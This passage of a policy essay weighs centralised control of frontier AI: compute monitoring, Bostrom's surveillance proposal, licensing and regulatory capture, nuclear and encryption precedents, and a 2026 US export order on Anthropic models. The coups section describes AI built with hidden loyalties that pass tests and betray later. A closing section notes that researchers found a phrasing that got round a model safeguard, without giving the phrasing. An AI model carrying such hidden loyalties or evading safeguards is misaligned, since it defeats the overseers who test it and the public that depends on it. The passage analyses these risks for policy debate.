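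The tools for monitoring data centres are also less reliable than their reported accuracy suggests. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. No published study gives the rate of false alarms for monitoring based on electricity alone. That rate matters for liberty because climate researchers also run large computers for weeks, and a false alarm could subject them to an inspection.

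Metering built into the chips would be more precise, but Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Work that began in 2026 would therefore finish between 2031 and 2034. By then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in so few companies, which would make it less practical to install meters everywhere.

### Bostrom's case for watching people

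The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from the harm a technology could do, rather than from hardware, and reached a far more intrusive conclusion. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn (Bostrom, 2019). Most balls are beneficial or mixed, but a black one would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. His best-known example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

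Ordinary policing relies on deterrence, so it would fail if individuals could cause mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to do so whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people, and states would have to stop nearly all of them before they acted.

He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" that could do this. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings, and officers who see something suspicious can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

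Bostrom argues that governments would need to build the system in advance, because they might have only hours or days of warning. They could leave most of its powers unused, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for any later ruler who wanted it. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate, and giving officials only the information they needed. He adds that a system built in calm times might be safer than one that frightened governments rush to build after an attack.

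*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Bostrom's plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". As a commenter there pointed out, Bostrom discusses the dangers himself. He says that despots could become safe from rebellion, majorities could stamp out unpopular ways of life, and people could stop saying anything provocative because everything is on record. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

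Bostrom's argument applies to AI only if a model that people can run at home would let one person kill on an enormous scale and no narrower defence would work. He would first try narrower defences, such as tracking dangerous materials and checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers. These resemble Howard's proposal to secure DNA printers.

Defenders of control can reply that it may prevent mass surveillance, because the public may demand that the state watch everybody if the weights of a truly dangerous model spread. Bostrom expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, many people would support locking up a hundred innocents for every real plotter. Inspecting a few dozen data centres seems mild by comparison, and it could allow time to develop vaccines and repair software. But inspections only postpone the problem if the same abilities later become cheap to reproduce. A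 government can also exaggerate a danger to get powers it already wanted.

### Favouring allies and silencing critics

A controller can also do harm through its choice of who gets access, even if it spies on no one. A newspaper or campaign group that relies on a frontier model has a reason not to offend whoever can take it away. The controller may never need to refuse anyone, as long as people believe that it might. Howard also worries that if people come to read and write mostly through one secret system, its owner could influence what they believe and censor what it dislikes.

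Howard thinks the spread of education and the vote has refuted the opponents of the Enlightenment, who held that people were too wicked to be free. He sees wide access to AI as the next step. He also cites research on "elite panic", the tendency of people in authority to assume that the public will behave badly in a disaster and needs controlling. His example, from the writer Rebecca Solnit, is the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, which turned people against one-party rule and revived civil society.

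This is good evidence about crowds, but Bostrom's argument concerns a tiny minority. Even if nearly everyone in Mexico City behaved admirably, it would still have been a catastrophe if one person in a million had used a weapon of mass destruction. Votes are also a poor comparison, because millions of other votes outweigh a foolish one, and nothing similar cancels out an engineered virus. Elite panic is a stronger reason to distrust the controllers, because if officials habitually overestimate how dangerous the public is, they will tend to restrict too much, especially after a frightening incident.

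The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, argues against government ownership of AI companies. Thierer wrote it in June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders argued for a 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies and the press reported preliminary talks between Trump administration officials and AI companies about shares or profits. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and partial stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He argues that under either form, officials would end up deciding which firms deserve support and which technical approaches get developed. He expects competition and innovation to suffer, and also sees dangers to free speech.

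Part-ownership creates a problem that licensing alone does not, because a government with shares in one lab makes money when it refuses permission to another. But Thierer's argument applies less to rules that treat all companies alike, and he recommends "generally applicable regulations" and broad taxes. He objects to official discretion over particular firms, which a licensing system may or may not involve.

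Defenders of licensing reply that democracies license doctors, pilots and banks, and that the licence holders still criticise the government. Three things help to restrain the licensing body: a statute lists the permitted grounds for refusal, a court can overturn a decision that ignores them, and publicity lets outsiders notice a pattern of unfair refusals. Suppose a regulator denies a campaign group access to a frontier model after the group criticised the government. If the law requires only good security and a clean record, and the public can see that a pro-government group with the same security was given access, the refused group has a strong case.

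Frontier AI strains each of these restraints. The reasons for a refusal may be secret, and courts can be cautious when officials say that lives are at stake. Bostrom recalls that in the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb, partly because its author believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. A federal judge blocked the article in 1979, and the government dropped the case only after a newspaper had printed similar material.

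Court challenges can also take too long to help. If the best model stays ahead for only a few months, a customer who wins in court after a year gains access to an old model. After the June 2026 order on foreigners' use of Anthropic's models, even Americans lost access, and no later judgment could restore the time they lost. Informal pressure is even harder to challenge. A lab that depends on government contracts might drop a customer after a phone call from an official, leaving no official decision for a judge to review.

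In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose rules that would help with secrecy. Every important decision would be recorded in writing beforehand, with the name of the person responsible and any objections. The state could classify the record's contents but not its existence. An outside supervisor would read it in full and have authority to stop the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". Their proposals mainly concern decisions to train and deploy models, but the same record could cover decisions to refuse access, though it would do little about the telephone call.

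### One project or several

Outside checks work only if someone outside understands what the developer is doing. The main worry about a single Western project is that outsiders might not. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, 2024) compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power and security, and tentatively concludes against a single project, mainly because of this worry.

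A single project would have no Western rivals to race against, which might give it more time for safety. The gain could be small, though. Regulation could also slow a race between several companies, and competition sometimes encourages safety, because companies examine one another's systems and want to look responsible.

Centralisation could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American computing power might give the United States a larger lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise in response, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and pausing a project founded to beat China would be politically hard.

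A single project would have fewer systems to defend than several would, and more government help with security, so theft would be less likely to succeed. It would also be a more valuable target, and might attract attacks earlier. Hadshar and Davidson expect that fewer groups could steal from a single project, but they doubt that this would stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive. One reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could impose strong security on all of them, though they say they aren't experts in this.

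They are more confident that centralisation would concentrate power. Rival labs employ people who can recognise misconduct in another lab and have a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems widely and cheaply. A single project would face neither pressure. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can oversee one project in more detail than five.

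Lawmakers could try to recreate these pressures, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson point out that such a rule would be a policy choice, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive. The project could abandon the rule once it was powerful enough to ignore lawmakers.

Their conclusion depends on a judgement about which danger is worse. They put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) below 10 per cent, and say a higher estimate could change their minds. Another reader thought they had missed the most important effect of centralisation, that it would slow progress a great deal. For someone who fears misaligned AI more than dictatorship, slower progress would be a reason to centralise.

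They also think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One compromise would limit a central project to safety tests and the first stage of training, and require it to share its near-best models with several companies. Another would keep several developers but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second is a form of licensing, so their case against a single project is not a case against licensing in general.

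### Coups and overmighty companies

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains why concentrated control of AI could threaten even an established democracy. A coup has always needed many people's cooperation, and soldiers or officials can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle in three ways:

- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
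- The leaders of an AI project could build in a hidden loyalty to themselves, so that military systems pass their tests and betray the state later.
- A small group could keep the strongest abilities in weapons design, strategy or hacking to itself.

Competition between developers helps most against hidden loyalties and exclusive access. A rival's experts might discover a hidden loyalty, and a government that bought its military systems from several suppliers wouldn't depend on any one of them. Competition helps less against a leader who openly buys obedient systems from every supplier. Guarding against such a leader requires laws on which commands the systems may obey, and people with the power to enforce those laws against the leader.

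Two of the three mechanisms could begin inside a private company. Cotra (2026) examines this possibility in *Could a company overpower nations?*, starting from the premise that defending against AI requires AI. Developers already need it to find and repair software flaws quickly enough, and she expects police forces and armies to become just as dependent on it. The leading American labs are currently within a few months of one another in capability, so each can offer a defence against the others' systems.

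A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI speeds up AI research. If research became ten times faster, a lab with a three-month lead would be ahead by thirty months of progress at the old pace. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the leader's AI would become too strong for any rival system to resist. The state would then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against the same AI. The company could have secretly trained it to obey the chief executive, even when the police and the army were using it. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the state.

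Cotra's scenario is a serious objection to leaving control with the labs, because the free market, sometimes presented as the alternative to a powerful government, itself produces an unelected ruler. The scenario depends on research speeding up sharply and on the leading lab keeping its ideas and weights to itself. If progress were steadier, rivals would stay close enough to limit what the leading lab could do.

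Keeping several labs at a similar level would address the danger directly, but Cotra notes that it is hard to arrange and leaves each lab less time for safety. She prefers two rules. Companies would have to sell anyone the models they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing that training. An outside body would need to verify compliance with both rules.

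Cotra's first rule conflicts with some cautious release plans, such as Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back while its partners repaired software flaws. Under the rule, the company would have had to sell the model at once or stop using it. An exception for urgent repairs seems reasonable, but someone would have to decide when the repairs were no longer urgent. A commenter on her essay thought the government was more likely to take over the companies, partly or wholly, and dictate what their models obey. That would prevent any company from becoming too powerful, but it would recreate the problem of the single project.

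### Global control: who could leave, and who could check

Belfield starts with national rules, under which companies would report large training runs and might eventually need approval for them. He then describes three international institutions, each modelled loosely on how states govern nuclear technology. They could develop one after another, but would concentrate power to very different degrees.

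| | Inspectorate | Chip treaty | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Set common safeguards and check that countries apply them | Track advanced chips and deny them to countries without certified rules | Train frontier models for the United States and its allies |
| Who builds models | Companies under national rules | Companies in certified countries | One public-private partnership |
| Main cost of leaving | Loss of shared research and benefits | Loss of chip imports | Loss of the project's models and computing power |
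| Who could check the controller | Member governments and their courts | Countries that make the chips | The partners, and any project outside |

The inspectorate, which Belfield calls an International AI Agency, threatens liberal government least. National courts and competing companies would remain in place, and a member country that disliked the agency's methods could withdraw without losing much. This also weakens the agency, because a country that wanted to train a forbidden model could withdraw just as easily.

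The chip treaty would discourage countries from leaving, because a country without certified rules could buy no more advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in producing AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control. A country that left would keep the chips it already had, however, and one able to make its own would lose little. The countries that host the key factories could leave most easily and could also exclude everyone else, so they would hold much of the power whatever the voting rules were.

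Exit also protects people inside the system. If one country starts denying government critics access to models, they can move abroad, and others can see how a freer system works. Bostrom's extreme case is a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group, which might leave no rival to show that another way was possible. But he also argues that, with some dangers, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would threaten everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. A treaty that covered only large data centres wouldn't force a choice between privacy and safety, which is a good reason to keep it narrow.

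Belfield thinks the joint project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than separate efforts by companies or by one state. Including allies would make it harder for one president to misuse the project. But his plan begins with a pilot and later absorbs the remaining projects, and most of Hadshar and Davidson's objections to a single Western developer would then apply. An ally that suspected misconduct would need its own experts inside the project and the legal power to halt it, because leaving would mean giving up the most advanced models.

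All three institutions would depend on checks that countries can trust, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least developed. The hardware may not need to be perfect, and Ansari argues for chips that show signs of tampering, which inspectors would look for. Countries can accept intrusive inspection if it is mutual. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Each had experts who could interpret what they saw, and each could withdraw if the other cheated. If a joint project absorbed every Western rival, no friendly country would have a comparable project to check it, and the main outside check might be a competing project in China.

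## Comparison: licensing and export control in other industries

Nobody has run a licensing system for frontier AI long enough to measure its effect on competition, but governments have controlled other industries for decades. Economists describe two ways rules can protect established firms. Compliance can cost small firms proportionally more than large ones, and an industry can influence the rules in its own favour.

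### Fixed compliance costs

Some costs of obeying a rule, such as legal advice, paperwork and audits, are about the same for every firm. Suppose they come to $30 million a year, and that firms would otherwise make a profit of 20 per cent of revenue. A firm with $10 billion in revenue would then make $1.97 billion instead of $2 billion, while a firm with $100 million in revenue would lose $10 million instead of making $20 million. A start-up with no revenue would have to raise the whole $30 million from investors.

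Real compliance costs usually rise with a firm's size, but more slowly than its revenue. MIT Sloan cites surveys that put the cost of complying with the EU's data protection law at $1.7 million for small and midsize firms and up to $70 million for larger ones. For the two firms in the example, those sums would be 1.7 per cent and 0.7 per cent of revenue. The small firm's share would be about two and a half times the large firm's, instead of a hundred times.

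If a frontier training run costs $300 million, compliance costs of $30 million add only a tenth, and an investor willing to fund the run would probably cover them too. Delay could matter more, because during a six-month licence review an incumbent can keep selling its already licensed model, while a newcomer earns nothing and its model goes out of date.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can lawfully coerce people, which no company can do. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

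Stigler thought most industries would rather have control over who can enter the market than cash from the government, because new firms would arrive to share the cash. His example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the oil refiners, but they would have had to split it with every new refinery. He expected voters to reject such a scheme in a direct and informed ballot. But voters can't decide every such question themselves, so they leave it to representatives, whom an industry can lobby.

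He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States allowed heavier lorries where many farmers owned one, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from them. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and therefore competed with the train. States with better roads also allowed heavier lorries, as a regulator concerned only with road damage would have done. The pattern fits a mixture of private and public interests.

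Stigler's general claim is too strong. A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of his paper lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a regulation can do good overall and still favour large firms. The 2010 US banking reforms, for instance, aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business.

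Regulatory capture doesn't always favour the biggest firms. Stigler noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the US oil import scheme, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. The fact that AI companies lobby therefore doesn't by itself show which of them a licensing law would favour.

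### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how firms handle the personal data of people in the EU. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a firm's worldwide revenue. The GDPR doesn't require firms to hold a licence, but it imposed new costs and legal risks on firms of every size on a known date, which makes it useful for studying the effect of compliance costs.

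Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that provide websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They scanned more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average site used about 15 per cent fewer vendors. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9 per cent kept Google's.

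They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the vendors' market shares in per cent:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

On this index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The index for all vendors rose 17 per cent within a week, from 146 to 171, and the index for advertising vendors rose from 348 to 436. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase, since concentration among the other vendors fell by about 6 per cent. Johnson and his coauthors suggest that websites may see a large vendor as the safer legal choice.

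By the end of 2018, concentration across all vendors was back to its old level, although concentration among advertising vendors was still 6.3 per cent higher. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could go back to their old habits, and the recovery may not mean that the effect of such laws is temporary. The study also has no clean comparison group, because the law applies to foreign sites that serve Europeans. The sudden change in the first week is therefore much better evidence of the law's effect than the slow recovery is.

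A later study, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024), did use a comparison group. It followed 294 publishers for 32 months and counted the trackers (software that collects data about visitors) on their sites. The average rose from 16.6 to 22.8 among publishers subject to the law, and from 9.3 to 19.4 among the others. If the first group's average had risen by as much as the second's, it would have reached 26.7. The law therefore seems to have lowered the average by about four trackers, or 15 per cent, and the difference lasted well beyond 2018. In a much larger but less complete sample of 29,735 publishers, the reduction was only about one tracker.

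Providers with a high market share accounted for 2.4 of those four lost trackers, or about 60 per cent. If they would otherwise have supplied more than 60 per cent of a site's trackers, their share still rose, so the loss does not necessarily contradict the finding that the law helped Google and Facebook.

The strongest evidence that GDPR deterred newcomers comes from mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47 per cent. In the paper's model, developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed the cost of making it. The law raises the cost and lowers the revenue, so apps that were only just worth launching never appear.

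The loss did harm because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so apps that would have succeeded went missing along with the worst. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Other changes in the store could explain part of the fall, and Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps to compare because the law covered nearly every app. Of the 650 developers they surveyed in Germany, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

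Studies of profits find smaller effects. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) analysed 276,638 firms in 31 countries outside the EU. Profits fell by 2.1 per cent at technology firms heavily exposed to European consumers, while sales held steady. The fall in profits faded after about a year, which suggests a one-off cost. Small firms did worse when size was measured by staff or assets, but not by sales, and Frey and Presidente urge caution because their data contain too few small firms. *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance* (Koski and Valmari, 2020) compared European companies with American ones and also found that small and midsize firms that rely heavily on data fared worst.

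*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and found that, 18 months after the regulation took effect, their weekly visits were down by 10 per cent. The smallest sites suffered the most.

The clearest parallel with AI is the behaviour of cautious customers. If a licensing law made a hospital partly responsible for the model it used, the hospital would probably choose a famous lab, even if a smaller developer's model was just as safe. The app results are less relevant to frontier developers, because one person can make an app for very little money but can't train a frontier model that way. They are more relevant to the many small companies that adapt existing models, which a badly drafted licensing law might also cover.

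### Airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board

GDPR raised the cost of doing business, but it didn't let officials block new companies from entering the market. The US Civil Aeronautics Board could block new airlines. From 1938 until Congress began to deregulate the industry in 1978, airlines needed the Board's approval to open or abandon an interstate route, or to change a fare.

According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Airline Deregulation* (2006), the country had 16 major "trunk" airlines in 1938 and only 10 in 1974, although the Board had received 79 applications from new airlines. The Board allowed only one airline on a route unless it thought there was enough demand for another. It set fares to cover an airline's costs plus a fixed return, so airlines had little reason to save money.

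*CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) concluded that the US Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) let airlines charge passengers as much as 50 to 100 per cent more than they could have without regulation. The Board had no authority over flights within a single state, so airlines operating within California or Texas could be compared with those it regulated. The General Accounting Office's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* estimated that travellers could have saved over $1 billion a year from 1969 to 1974 if the regulated airlines had operated more like the less regulated ones.

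New airlines entered the market once Congress removed the barrier. GAO (1985) counted 37 interstate airlines in 1984, up from 30 in 1978. The average number of competitors on a route rose from 2.2 in 1980 to 3.5 in 2005, and the median return fare fell by 38 per cent after inflation, from $414 to $256. Deregulation can't explain all of this fall, because fares per mile had been falling since the early 1960s, after jets came into service, and didn't fall any faster after 1978.

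Many of the newcomers failed. The established airlines held on to take-off slots and airport gates, and used frequent-flyer schemes to keep their customers. GAO found that by 1988 the government had approved 26 mergers and the five largest airlines carried 74 per cent of traffic. More mergers turned eight airlines into four between 2008 and 2013. GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026) reports that the United States now has fewer major airlines than at any time since 1978, yet average fares were 15 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2007. The number of competitors had risen on the busiest routes and fallen on the quietest.

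An industry may therefore stay concentrated after its licensing law is repealed, and a few companies may still compete hard for each customer. In AI, data centres and chips could protect the leading labs much as airport slots and gates protected the airlines.

The Board is a poor guide to most proposals for AI licensing, because it decided whether the public needed another airline. Anderljung and colleagues want a regulator to assess whether a developer is safe and secure. New airlines still need a similar licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks that they can fly safely, and this requirement didn't prevent the wave of new airlines after 1978. The Board's record is more relevant to a single national AI project, or to any body that would decide how many developers there should be. It would also become relevant if safety standards were so vague that officials could refuse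 anyone they chose.

### Licences that helped newcomers

A licence can open a market under the right conditions, as with medicines. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and Peltzman points out that large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Until 1984, this expense also held back American makers of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, because they generally had to repeat the clinical trials to copy a recent drug.

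In 1984 Congress let makers of generic drugs apply for approval with much less evidence. A manufacturer now has to show that its product contains the same active ingredient as the original drug, that the body absorbs it in the same way, and that its factory meets the required standard. Generics filled about 19 per cent of American prescriptions in 1984 and fill about 90 per cent today.

Patients can't test a generic drug themselves and have seldom heard of its manufacturer. Official approval gives them and their pharmacists a reason to trust it. Without approval, they might have stayed with the famous brand, as many websites stayed with Google. But this trust depends on honest officials. In 1989, investigators found that some generic manufacturers had bribed Food and Drug Administration staff and submitted false data.

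An AI regulator could copy part of this system by offering a shorter review to a newcomer whose model was no more capable than one already on the market. Approval would reassure customers who had never heard of the company. But no test can show that two models are equally safe as reliably as chemists can show that two pills contain the same substance. A model can match another on every benchmark and still behave differently when someone tries to misuse it. The shorter review also wouldn't help a newcomer that wanted to overtake the leaders.

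### Exempting small firms

Lawmakers can also exempt the firms that can least afford the fixed costs of regulation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and places its heaviest duties on frontier developers above the same revenue threshold. Neither law requires developers to get permission to train or release a model, so we can't use them to judge how licensing would affect competition.

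In the earlier example, the $100 million firm would now pay nothing, and the $10 billion firm would still pay 0.3 per cent. The burden shifts to firms just over the threshold. A company with $500 million in revenue and a 20 per cent profit margin earns $100 million. If crossing the threshold costs it $30 million a year, its profit falls to $70 million, and it needs $650 million in revenue to earn $100 million again. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents should cost far less than $30 million, so the problem is probably minor under these two laws. It would be more serious for a full licence, unless the duties increased gradually with size.

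Revenue is also only a rough measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it sold anything, and exempting it would protect competition but reduce safety. A threshold based on computing power would cover that start-up, but would also bring back the fixed cost for new competitors.

An exemption for small developers does not help them win customers who prefer a supplier that a regulator has checked, so some might want the option of applying for approval voluntarily. The exemption also does not prevent regulatory capture, since companies can lobby over who qualifies.

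### The nuclear treaty

Plans for international control of AI often draw on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire one and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits every member to negotiate towards disarmament.

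In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

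This is a much better record than Kennedy feared, but the treaty is only part of the reason. Nuclear weapons are expensive, and many countries that could have built them relied on American protection instead. Inspections also missed a great deal at first. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty, and inspectors discovered how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

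Theft helped spread nuclear technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, stole designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges and took them to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed about a decade of industrial work before it could make a bomb, and Libya never became able to make one. Someone who stole model weights would face no such delay, so an AI treaty would depend much more on preventing theft than a nuclear treaty does.

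Excluded countries have complained of unequal treatment from the start. Indian politicians called the Non-Proliferation Treaty "nuclear apartheid" because it let five countries keep their weapons for having tested one before 1967. The five hold far fewer warheads than they did at the height of the Cold War, but none has disarmed. In 2008, the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to let India buy civilian technology although it had never joined the treaty, and some members saw this as a reward for staying out. More than 120 countries voted in 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has signed it.

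A similar treaty for AI could cause more resentment. A country without nuclear weapons can still have a modern economy, but one without frontier models might fall behind in medicine, software and science as well as in war. Countries outside the privileged group would have a strong reason to refuse to sign, or to cheat, unless they received access to the models and trusted the privileged countries not to cut it off during a dispute.

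### Encryption in the 1990s

Nuclear controls rely on materials and factories that are hard to hide. Encryption software needs neither, and anyone can copy it, so the American attempt to restrict its export is a closer comparison for control over model weights.

In the early 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell it freely to Americans but needed a government licence to export it. In practice, they could easily get approval to export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker trying every key would have about a trillion to test at 40 bits and more than 10³⁸ at 128 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke the weaker encryption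 in eight days with computers he could use at work.

People who wanted strong encryption found ways to get it. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years, then dropped the case. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters also published its code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, helped write a free version of the encryption that web browsers used. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

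The controls left much foreign web traffic weakly protected for several years, because most people use whatever software is readily available, and this helped American intelligence agencies. But American companies were losing sales to foreign ones, and weak keys were no longer secure enough for online shopping and banking. The government let companies export 56-bit products from the end of 1996 if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998, a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that could break a 56-bit key in under three days. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000, the government allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single review.

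The weak versions were still causing security problems long afterwards. In 2015, security researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could make them use one. Americans were exposed as well, although the rules had never limited the encryption they could use.

This history supports Howard's claim that restriction favours people who ignore the rules. A foreign bank that obeyed them had weak encryption, while a criminal who downloaded PGP had strong encryption. The history gives less support to the claim that controls on AI models would fail in the same way. A good programmer could write strong encryption from published descriptions, but to rebuild a frontier model from published papers he would also need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. An export rule can withhold a real capability as long as the lab keeps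 its weights secret and foreign developers have nothing as good. Once foreign developers offer something similar, as they did with encryption, the rule mostly makes American companies lose customers.

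## Case: the United States export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which had lifted most of its limits on encryption exports in 2000, applied its export rules to two AI models. It sent the order to Anthropic in a private letter on a Friday afternoon, and by that night no customer anywhere could use the company's best model. The case lets readers compare fears about central control with something a government actually did.

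### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had decided that no existing safeguards were good enough to let the public use such a model.

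The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and apologised to customers.

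Both sides said they wanted a quick settlement. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but he kept the controls on Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

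The department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic listed four:

- Designated officials will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping them run tests before release.
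- The company will quickly tell the government about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show it threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic says that these commitments combine work it was already doing with new proposals, but it made them from a weak bargaining position, while its main product was off the market. They don't bind other developers. If officials came to expect the same from everyone, a large lab could spare staff and computing power for government testers much more easily than a newcomer could.

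### What the bypass did

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to phrase requests that got round one of Fable 5's safeguards. The administration saw their report. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, says this raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model.

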